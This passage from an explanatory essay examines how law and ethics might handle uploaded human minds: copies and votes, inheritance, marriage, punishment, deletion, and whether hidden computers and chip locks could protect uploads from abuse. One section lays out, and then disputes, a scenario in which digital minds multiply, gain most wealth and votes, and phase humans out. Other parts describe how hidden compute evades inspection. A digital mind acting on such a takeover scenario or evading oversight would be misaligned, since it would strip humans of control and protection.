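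Making copies share one vote also wouldn't stop uploads of the dead from outnumbering living voters. If every generation had 1,000 people who uploaded at death and kept voting, four generations of uploads would outvote one living generation by four to one. The Escapist reports Rothblatt's reply that each new generation of uploads would bring newer ideas, but objects that this works only while the newer uploads outnumber the older ones. Legislators could avoid the problem by giving uploads no vote. In a 2009 talk about whether the android Data from *Star Trek* should vote, Rothblatt pointed out that corporations are legal persons but cannot vote.

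### Estates and debts

According to Rothblatt, an upload could become a legal person if either a court canceled the death certificate or an official issued a new birth certificate. She thinks the choice should not affect how many versions the law can accommodate. However, it would make a great difference to what happens to Ruth's bank account.

Cancelling Ruth's death certificate would put her daughter's inheritance at risk, while a new birth certificate would leave the upload with nothing unless Ruth's will provided for her. Without a will, American states generally give an estate to the spouse and close relatives, and a copy is neither. The nearest precedent may be a child conceived from stored sperm or eggs after a parent has died. California lets such a child inherit if the parent agreed in writing and the pregnancy began within two years. Deadlines like this exist so that families can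 eventually spend the money. Ruth also agreed in writing, but an upload that first runs a century after her death would miss any such deadline.

A birth certificate is the better option for that reason. Ruth could put money in a trust for her upload, and her daughter could rely on keeping the rest.

If the trust holds $1 million and the firm starts four instances of Ruth, each gets $250,000. If the firm then starts a fifth, either she gets nothing or the others each have to give her $50,000. She remembers earning the money as clearly as they do. If shares are recalculated every time someone starts the scan again, no instance can safely spend anything. With 1,000 instances, each would get $1,000, enough for about three weeks of running time at $2 an hour. Ruth would do better to limit the number of instances in advance and have any instance who later copies herself divide only her own share.

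A participant in *Ideas wanted* proposed deterring illegal copying by transferring the copier's property and legal rights to the copy. Another asked what would happen if he made 100 copies before anyone stopped him, since a hundredth of his property and social benefits might be too little to live on. The penalty would then harm the copies, even though they had done nothing wrong.

Some property is hard to divide because every copy has it. All of Ruth's instances know her methods for negotiating contracts, and any one could ruin the others' business by selling those methods. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies might share rights in their intellectual property and reputation, and that the law might have to restrict what a single copy can sell.

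All the instances should share liability for debts from before the copying. If nobody were liable, Ruth could borrow $100,000, give it to a copy and delete herself. If each of 1,000 instances owed the whole sum separately, the lender could collect it 1,000 times. The law already has a rule for business partners called "joint and several liability". A lender can demand the full amount from any partner but can collect it only once, and whoever pays can recover the others' shares. Under this rule, each of the 1,000 instances would end up paying $100, provided the one who paid the lender could find the others.

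Debts incurred after the copying are different, since one instance has no control over another's spending. *What If the Mindware Is Buggy* takes a harsher position, that the original must accept any rewards or penalties that befall a certified mindclone. Under that rule, a careful original could go bankrupt because her mindclone gambled. Married couples sometimes run a similar risk, but they can see each other's bank statements and leave the marriage.

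### Who is still married?

Death ends a marriage, so Ruth's husband is free to marry again. If a court later cancels her death certificate, he might have two wives. Under German law, if a missing spouse comes back after a court has declared them dead, the new marriage stands and the old one ends, unless both newlyweds knew that the missing spouse had been alive. The same rule would protect the second marriage if Ruth's upload expected to return to her husband.

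Suppose a married woman is uploaded and copied into 1,000 instances. If her husband hasn't remarried, all of them may remember the wedding and still love him, but a promise he made to one woman can't reasonably make him the husband of 1,000. The fairest rule is that none of them is his wife until he and one of them agree to marry again. This would be cruel to the instances, who would wake up to learn that they were single, but any other rule would marry him to someone without his consent.

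Neither Rothblatt nor the LessWrong proposal explains which copy would stay married to her husband if an upload copied herself after marrying. The couple could decide before the copying that one instance will stay married and the other will wake up divorced. The divorced copy would remember agreeing to take that chance. A law could also require the husband's consent, since under Rothblatt's default he would otherwise be married to one person in two places.

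If the daughter were ten years old, her interests would matter more than the instances' claims. A family court could treat two instances like separated parents, each with a duty to support her, and decide where she should live. If 1,000 instances of her mother wanted to raise her, the court would have to refuse most of them.

### A crime committed before copying

Suppose Ruth steals $200,000 from a client in March and makes herself into 1,000 instances in June. The police discover the theft in July. All 1,000 instances remember it and have the character of someone who would commit it. A human thief would have got three years in prison.

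Suppose an uploaded person commits a theft that carries a three-year sentence, then is copied until there are 1,000 instances. If the court jails none of them because the thief no longer exists as one person, copying becomes a way to escape punishment. If it divides the sentence equally, each instance serves about 26 hours, which would do little to deter future thieves. If it jails one instance chosen by lot, 999 equally guilty ones go free. If it jails them all for the full term, it imposes 3,000 years of prison for one theft.

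Bostrom and Shulman offer a principle that could justify the last option. The law already holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and several copies may be more closely related to one another than a person is to herself years ago. They apply this principle to shared rights and responsibilities in general and don't discuss prison. Full sentences would also preserve deterrence, because Ruth in March could not expect any future version of herself to receive a lighter sentence. But 3,000 years is hardly necessary as retribution for a single theft, and a host that had copied her against her will would have multiplied her punishment.

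Repayment is easier to justify. The client lost $200,000, so the instances should owe it jointly, like any other debt from before the copying. To protect the public, a court could bar every instance from handling clients' money. It might reasonably sentence each instance to less than three years in prison, but much more than 26 hours.

An instance of Ruth started from a January backup would be innocent of the March theft, although she might have gone on to commit it. Ruth would therefore have a reason to delete every guilty instance and restore the backup, leaving nobody to imprison. The January instance could still have to return any stolen money she held, but punishing her would mean punishing her for her character.

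If an instance commits a crime after the copying, it is hard to prove which one did it. Thieves stole jewellery worth millions of euros from a Berlin department store in 2009, and DNA on a glove matched a pair of identical twins. The authorities released both because they couldn't show which twin had been there. Ruth's 1,000 instances would be even harder to tell apart, unless their computers kept reliable logs.

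Rothblatt's idea of shared identity would avoid the question, because the original would be punished for what her mindclone did, even if she had been asleep at the time. Bostrom and Shulman consider a group of copies that is willing to sacrifice individual members. Prison won't deter a copy who doesn't mind being caught, so they suggest aiming penalties at the group's goals or at whoever made the copies. Their approach seems fairer than Rothblatt's rule if Ruth made a copy in order to commit the crime, but less fair if the copy came up with the crime alone.

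### Pausing, deleting and restoring

Rothblatt compares saving and closing a conscious program to putting it into suspended animation, and deleting it to killing. Pausing an instance is not killing her if someone will resume her, but she could lose everyone she knows during a long pause. Pausing her without her consent is therefore closer to kidnapping than to murder. If the host never intends to resume her, the pause differs from murder only because someone else still could.

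Whether deleting one of many instances is killing depends partly on how long they have been apart. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), physicist Adrian Kent considers instances that never diverge. In his thought experiment, isolated computers run the same life of a woman named Alice many times, with identical surroundings and identical "random" events, and he asks whether this is worth many lives or about the same as one. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* poses a similar problem with 100 copies of a simulated world that cannot communicate with one another.

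If someone switched off one of the identical Alices, no memory or plan would be lost, because the others would go on to have every experience she would have had. People who think repeating an experience adds nothing would see little harm in this. If, as Bostrom and Shulman hold, each run adds its own experience, switching her off would remove all the experiences in her future. They concede in a footnote that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person.

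Working uploads would rarely stay identical for long. Two instances of Ruth diverge as soon as different clients speak to them. If the host deletes one after an hour, it destroys an hour of memories that exist nowhere else. After a year, it also destroys friendships and half-finished work, and after 30 years, a person whom nobody who knew her would confuse with the other. Even an hour-old instance also loses her future, which the survivor will not live for her. If she asks to keep running, the existence of a near-twin is a poor reason to refuse, just as the law doesn't excuse a murder because the victim had an identical twin.

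The proposals disagree sharply about a host who keeps 1,000 instances of Ruth for a year and then deletes 999 of them. Under the rule in *3. Uploading*, the one unit of moral worth survives in the last instance, though its author might still object to the deletions. Shulman and Bostrom worry about this kind of turnover, in which a host erases mature minds after very short lives to make room for more profitable ones. They argue that if dying young is a great loss for someone who could have lived long, such minds may have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives.

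Rothblatt has given two answers to whether an original may delete a mindclone. *What If the Mindware Is Buggy* argues that an original who painlessly ends a certified mindclone does not commit murder, because their shared identity lives on, but that ending an uncertified conscious program would be a form of murder. Rothblatt admits that this seems ironic and compares it to the law's leniency towards people who harm themselves. By 2014, according to The Escapist, she was arguing that deleting a mindclone should carry the same penalties as abusing a mind in a biological brain. The later answer is better, because the earlier one gives a mindclone who wants to live good reason to fail certification. If she spent a year proving how closely she resembled her original and passed, she would lose her protection.

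If hosts permanently saved an upload's full state whenever they ended an instance, most deletions could later be reversed. Bostrom and Shulman recommend this practice for the most advanced AI systems and suggest spending perhaps 0.1% of the running budget on it. But a host that ended 1,000 uploaded instances every evening, at two petabytes each, would have to save two million terabytes a day unless it stored only what had changed since the morning.

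The same reasoning applies to backups. If a fire destroys the computer running Ruth, restoring last month's backup rescues most of her. If the host overwrites a healthy instance with that backup, it destroys a month of her life, and if the backup is ten years old, it comes much closer to killing her. A host that wants an older version can save the newer one first and start the backup separately, so it has little excuse for overwriting anyone. The restored Ruth would not miss the ten years, but she would not recognize a man she had met and married during them.

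## Which protections could be enforced?

Laws on wages, votes or deletion would protect an upload only if somebody could find out that it existed. Ruth's host could break all of these laws on a computer in a locked room, and Ruth would have no way to call for help. The main proposals differ in how much they depend on someone discovering a hidden upload.

| Protection | What it needs | How it could fail |
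|---|---|---|
| A ban on making uploads | Control of every laboratory able to scan a human brain | One laboratory breaks it, or one country refuses to join |
| Licences for hosts | Inspectors who can find hosts and tell what their machines are running | Unlicensed hosts buy their own machines or rent a little from many providers |
| A guardian or trust that holds the scan | Loyal, well-funded trustees who last for decades | Trustees sell out, or a thief already has a copy |
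| A right to stop or move | A private line to the outside, money and a second host | The host blocks the line or keeps the original scan |
| Criminal penalties for copying or torture | Evidence, and a suspect within reach | Nobody discovers the crime |

A ban would be easiest to enforce before the first upload exists. Scanning a human brain would require a great many electron microscopes and storage for zettabytes of images, which would be hard to hide. But a single violation would defeat the ban. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, but the girls were already alive. An illegal upload would also already exist by the time anyone was punished, and a law that ordered its deletion might kill the person it was meant to protect.

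Licensing would work best on companies that advertise, since people who steal uploads would not apply for a license. Regulators could require licensed companies to log every copy and edit, admit inspectors and carry insurance.

With a *trust*, Ruth could encrypt her scan and divide the key among five trustees so that any three could unlock it, but no fewer. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979. But the trust might expire too soon, because many American states enforce a trust for a purpose, rather than for a person, for at most 21 years. Delaware and some others have dropped that limit. Once the trustees release the scan to a host, they also depend on the host's honesty.

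A *right to stop or move* is hard to check. Even if every instance could speak privately to an inspector once a month, a dishonest host could start a fresh copy of Ruth, treat it well for an hour and send it to the interview in place of the one who has worked for six years. The right would also have to cover the scan, or the host could start Ruth again from it after she stopped.

*Criminal penalties* deter people in proportion to the chance of getting caught. On the earlier invented figures, a thief who runs one stolen copy of Ruth makes $3 an hour, or about $26,000 a year. If the police catch one such thief in 1,000 each year, the fine would have to exceed $26 million to make the theft unprofitable on average. Under the minimum wage Hanson warned about, it would have to be six times as large. Prison would be a more realistic threat, but it would also require catching thieves more often.

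### How a stolen upload disappears

Suppose an engineer at the storage company steals a copy of Ruth's scan. The scan is two petabytes, which fits on about 70 large hard disks. Nothing is missing, because the company still has its original. The company might discover the theft from a log of who read the file, unless the engineer also manages the logs.

The thief then needs an emulator and a computer, which can stay off the internet. An instance that reviews contracts needs only the documents, which the thief can bring in on a memory stick. Someone who runs her out of cruelty needs no documents. If the police start asking questions, the thief can send the file abroad in a day or two and wipe the disks.

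Ruth may not know that anything is wrong, because the thief can lie to her and restart her, as the operators do in *Lena*. Relatives notice when a person is kidnapped, but nobody would report this Ruth missing, because the lawful copy is still in storage. The thief's main weakness is the computer, because its electricity use and heat could be detected.

### Could anyone find the computer?

Researchers have studied a similar problem because governments may one day agree to limit AI development and would want to catch cheats. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines which hidden computing sites investigators could find, measuring their size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that satellites can see, so most such sites are detectable if nobody is hiding them. A site with 1,000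 has chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

The first uploads might need enough hardware to be found. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the earlier estimate of 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes for a human brain would fill 16,000 to 33,000 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one simplified human-scale model ran on 14,000 graphics processors. But they also cite 2008 estimates that a human emulation needs anywhere from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, and a single H100 can perform roughly the lowest number. Programs that update a neuron only when a signal arrives, instead of every tenth of a millisecond, could cut the calculation by a few orders of magnitude. The model would still need as much memory, but a host willing to run it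 slowly could use a slower, cheaper kind.

Uploads that are cheap to run would be much harder to find, because they would use little electricity. If Ruth costs $2 an hour to run and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, she can't use more than 20 kilowatts, about as much as ten electric heaters. The low running cost that makes uploads worth exploiting would therefore also make a single stolen one almost undetectable. A thousand copies in one building might draw up to 20 megawatts, so a large secret workforce would be easier to spot than one upload being tortured.

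The owner could avoid this by spreading the copies over many buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends inspections and infrared images to find hidden AI computers, but warns that developers are getting better at dividing AI training among many small sites. Ruth's copies would be even easier to divide because they don't need to communicate with each other.

A government could hide far more. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could run the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips under the sea, though maintenance would be so difficult that only secrecy could justify the cost. Mines would be easier to work in. A company that wanted cheap contract lawyers would be unlikely to go to such trouble, but an intelligence service that had stolen a diplomat's scan might, and it would need a much smaller site.

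Even if investigators find the building, they may not learn what is running inside. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that nuclear inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, whereas forbidden computations leave no physical trace. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models an indirect test, which recognises undeclared training by a regular rhythm in a site's power use that is absent when the site only runs finished AI systems. Nobody has developed such a test for uploads. It might reveal that an emulated brain was running, but not whether the person had agreed to it or was in pain.

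*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. A host would struggle to bring in Ruth's two petabytes unnoticed over a connection monitored this way. But the method would miss disks carried in by hand, and it doesn't address undeclared machines.

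Informers might work better than any of these instruments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates spies, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year. A firm with 1,000 stolen copies of Ruth needs technicians and salespeople, and a reward might persuade one of them to report it. But someone who keeps a single copy at home may have no colleagues who could report him.

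### Locks on the chips

Encryption alone can't protect an upload while an ordinary computer is running it, but some newer chips have a "trusted execution environment", a sealed area where a program can run without the machine's owner reading it. Ruth's trustees could release her decryption key only to chips verified as genuine, so a thief who copied the encrypted file couldn't run it.

The technology to enforce these protections isn't ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways to control AI hardware and finds that the strongest are the least mature. The sealed areas on Nvidia's H100 do not yet work across several chips, and an upload might need thousands. Chips that measure and limit their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. A location check could come sooner. Servers in known places would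 time a chip's replies, and because no signal travels faster than light, the chip could not appear closer than it was.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof case containing a second processor that enforces rules on the AI chip. For an upload, those rules might allow only one instance to run, forbid edits without a guardian's signature and keep a record of its running time that the host could not forge. The inspector in the earlier example would then know which copy of Ruth she was talking to.

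Some controls designed for AI would hurt the upload instead of the host. Under offline licensing, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends, a chip stops or slows down unless an outside authority renews its permission. One version that Ansari describes cuts an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. If her host broke the rules, Ruth might experience less than four days in a year while her daughter aged normally. Other designs erase a chip's secrets when someone opens the case, which could erase Ruth if she had no backup.

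The locks would not keep everyone out either. Ansari expects good hardware to make cheating too expensive for companies and most criminals. A state laboratory could break into a few chips but not thousands. This is fairly reassuring for an AI treaty, because a serious violation needs thousands, but much less so for Ruth. Anyone who extracted her key once could decrypt her file and run it on older machines without locks.

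Checking on Ruth's welfare would also mean invading her privacy. Ansari describes a tension between keeping customers' data private and verifying what they do with it. To establish that a host was not torturing Ruth, an inspector might need to see what was happening in her mind, and a thief would want much the same access.

### Permissive countries

A cloud company can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, but Ansari notes that the customer can move to a provider in a less regulated country. A small state might welcome hosts for the tax revenue, as some have welcomed online casinos. Chips designed not to run outside approved countries could prevent this. But they would also give great power to the few countries that make advanced chips, especially the United States, and countries that import chips would resist.

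Governments could instead stop their own citizens from buying the work. Since 2022 the US has presumed that goods from China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour, and importers must prove otherwise. But a contract review arrives as text, and a customs officer couldn't tell whether Ruth or an AI model had written it, so the buyer would have to demand proof from the seller's hardware.

Torturers might also be caught when they travel, because the UN Convention against Torture requires member states to prosecute or extradite suspects found on their territory, wherever the crime took place. But the treaty covers only torture of a "person", and only when officials are involved or consent, so governments would have to extend it to cover torture of an upload by a private host.

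### Abuse imagery and human trafficking

Images of child sexual abuse are another kind of illegal file that people can copy, hide and send abroad. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds them and has them removed, confirmed 311,610 reports in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It also added 317,101 images and videos to a list of "hashes", short codes that let companies recognise known files automatically.

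Removal can be quick where companies cooperate. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Children and victims of child sexual abuse are being failed* reports that Britain hosted only 951, or 0.3%, of the child sexual abuse webpages found in 2025, and that over 88% of those were removed within 24 hours. Servers in the European Union hosted 63%, according to MLex's *EU hosts 63% of world's CSAM webpages, IWF says in 2025 report* (2026), and the charity's chief executive blamed the lack of a clear legal framework there. The trade has still grown. STV News' *Number of websites selling child abuse images doubled last year* reports that the charity found 15,031 commercial sites in 2025, up from 7,028 the year before. The charity wants payment companies to be required to detect and report links that sell access.

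Companies must also be able to search for stolen copies. *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026), from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), reports that an EU exemption allowing platforms to scan voluntarily for abuse expired on 3 April 2026. During an earlier gap in the law, which began in December 2020, reports concerning the EU fell by about 58%. According to the NZ Herald, NCMEC counted 29.2 million incidents worldwide in 2024, down from 36.2 million in 2023, and thought the most likely reason was that Facebook had begun encrypting messages. The kind of encryption that protected Ruth's scan would also make a stolen copy harder for the police to find.

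Hashes would be less useful for finding stolen uploads than for finding abusive images. People who trade images have to send them to each other, which gives companies a chance to recognise them, but a thief can run Ruth without sending her to anyone. Encrypting the scan would change its hash, and a running instance changes all the time, so its hash would too. Deletion, which helps the victim of an abusive image, might kill a conscious upload.

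Human trafficking is closer to what would happen to Ruth. Under a UN protocol adopted in 2000, a victim's consent doesn't count if the trafficker used force, deception or abuse of power. A similar rule would stop a host that had lied to Ruth from using her contract as a defence. But enforcement has been weak. The International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021, while governments reported only about 7,100 trafficking convictions to the US State Department for 2023, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

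Coercion is also much harder to recognise automatically than a known picture. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 226 million reports of child sexual exploitation since its tip line opened, but just over 300,000 of them concerned child sex trafficking. Since 2024 American law has required platforms to report such trafficking as well as images, and NCMEC records a 323% rise in trafficking reports. The rise may mean only that companies are reporting more, and it doesn't show how many children were rescued.

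Trafficking victims have to eat, often meet customers or neighbours, and sometimes run away. Ruth can do none of these things. If the police unplugged the computer to rescue her, she might lose everything since her last backup. If they rescued 1,000 instances, somebody would have to pay about $17.5 million a year to keep them running, and nobody could be sure there wasn't another copy elsewhere.

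### Should anyone create minds that want freedom?

If nobody can protect uploads reliably, perhaps nobody should make them. Another argument against making them is based on concern for humans. It uses a distinction between digital minds that are content to serve and those that want to own themselves, choose their work and stay switched on. An unedited upload would be the second kind.

The argument is that people will come to see these minds as deserving moral concern and freely give them rights. The minds would multiply faster than humans and work more cheaply, until they held most of the wealth and, unless the law limited voting by copies, most of the votes. They would then decide how much to spend on humans. Even minds with ordinary human values and no hostility might gently phase humans out if the resources that support one human could give good lives to thousands of digital people. The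 conclusion is that societies should avoid creating minds that want freedom.

Each step of this argument is open to doubt. The public may never grant such rights. If competition pushes wages down to the cost of hardware, as Hanson expects, most copies would never get rich. Rich digital minds might support humans anyway, at a cost that could be trivial to them, as people today care for grandparents and protect rare species. The two groups could also live under separate governments.

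Creating minds that don't want freedom might be worse than creating minds that do. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have argued that it would be wrong to design a being with human-like moral status to undervalue itself. A rule against uploads that want freedom would give a host an excuse to edit Ruth until she no longer wanted it. Legislators who accepted Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument would have to ban that kind of editing too.

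The danger to humans comes mainly from the number of digital minds. If each dying person could become a single upload with no right to copy itself, the number of uploads would grow only as fast as people died. Uploads might still outnumber the living after several generations, but societies would have decades to adjust. If people obeyed it, a limit on copying would therefore address much of the concern without preventing anyone from surviving as an upload.

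### Whom to upload first

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, assume that an upload would become superintelligent, so they want to choose the first person to upload very carefully. Their criteria draw on how astronauts and the Human Genome Project's DNA donors were selected. Candidates should be volunteers aged 21 to 65 who are happy, kind and not much interested in power. They would exclude people with brain injuries, any of several psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violence, as well as the research team and their relatives. Finalists would live with the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, to give them time to understand the risks and withdraw.

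The paper suggests asking a volunteer's close relatives for consent too, because uploading would leave neither the volunteer nor the family with any secrets. According to the paper, research on an upload would arguably also come under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's rules for medical research, because those rules cover identifiable human data. That would give an upload some ethical protection even if the law treated it as a thing.

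Some of the criteria would make the upload easier to exploit. The paper favours someone passive who dislikes conflict. Those traits might reassure the public, but a dishonest host would look for them too. If the first scan leaked, as in *Lena*, that person could become the most copied worker in the world. It might be wiser to choose someone kind but stubborn who would complain loudly about mistreatment.

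The age limit and health rules raise a more basic problem. Feygin and colleagues plan lifelong support for the volunteer, but today's scanning methods destroy the brain, so a healthy 40-year-old would have to die to take part. A terminally ill person would give up far less, but many terminally ill people would be too old or have a disease that affects the brain.

Given the risks, the authors would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, so that the team could work on safeguards without depending on one unpredictable mind. They leave open whether it would be ethical to end an upload that stopped working on the project, and whether a contract signed by the original person would bind the upload. Those questions would need answers before anyone recruited the team, because an upload might refuse to work from the start.

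### What protection would cost

Weak protection could put people off uploading. McKenzie and colleagues mention the fear of having one's mind run on a system controlled by someone with different interests, and suggest that this fear might be worse for people who believe the upload would really be them. Trustworthy inspectors would give those people a reason to sign up.

But somebody has to pay the inspectors. Suppose Ruth leaves a fund that produces $15,000 a year. If running her at normal speed costs $2 an hour, she could afford to run at about 86% of that speed. If a guardian, inspections and insurance cost $10,000 a year, the remaining $5,000 would pay for only about 29%. Wealthier uploads would barely notice the difference, while people with small savings might be unable to afford a lawful host and turn to an illegal one.

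Secrecy can also make survival less likely. If an archive has a 1% chance each year of losing Ruth's file, the chance that it still has the file after a century is 37%. With three independent archives, the chance that at least one still has it rises to 75%. But if each archive also has a 0.1% chance each year of leaking the file while holding it, the chance of a leak over the century is 17% with three archives, compared with 6% with one. LoadBear, who wanted above all to survive, accepted the risk and let anyone download him.

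A ban would take that choice away from everyone. In the series *Upload*, activists campaign for everyone's right to be uploaded, not for the rights of uploads, and JURIST's commentators compare this to demanding the right to enter a labour camp. A dying woman might still prefer a risky second life to none. She could ask her trustees to destroy the key if the law ever stopped protecting uploads, but that would end her chance of returning and wouldn't protect a copy that someone had already stolen and decrypted.
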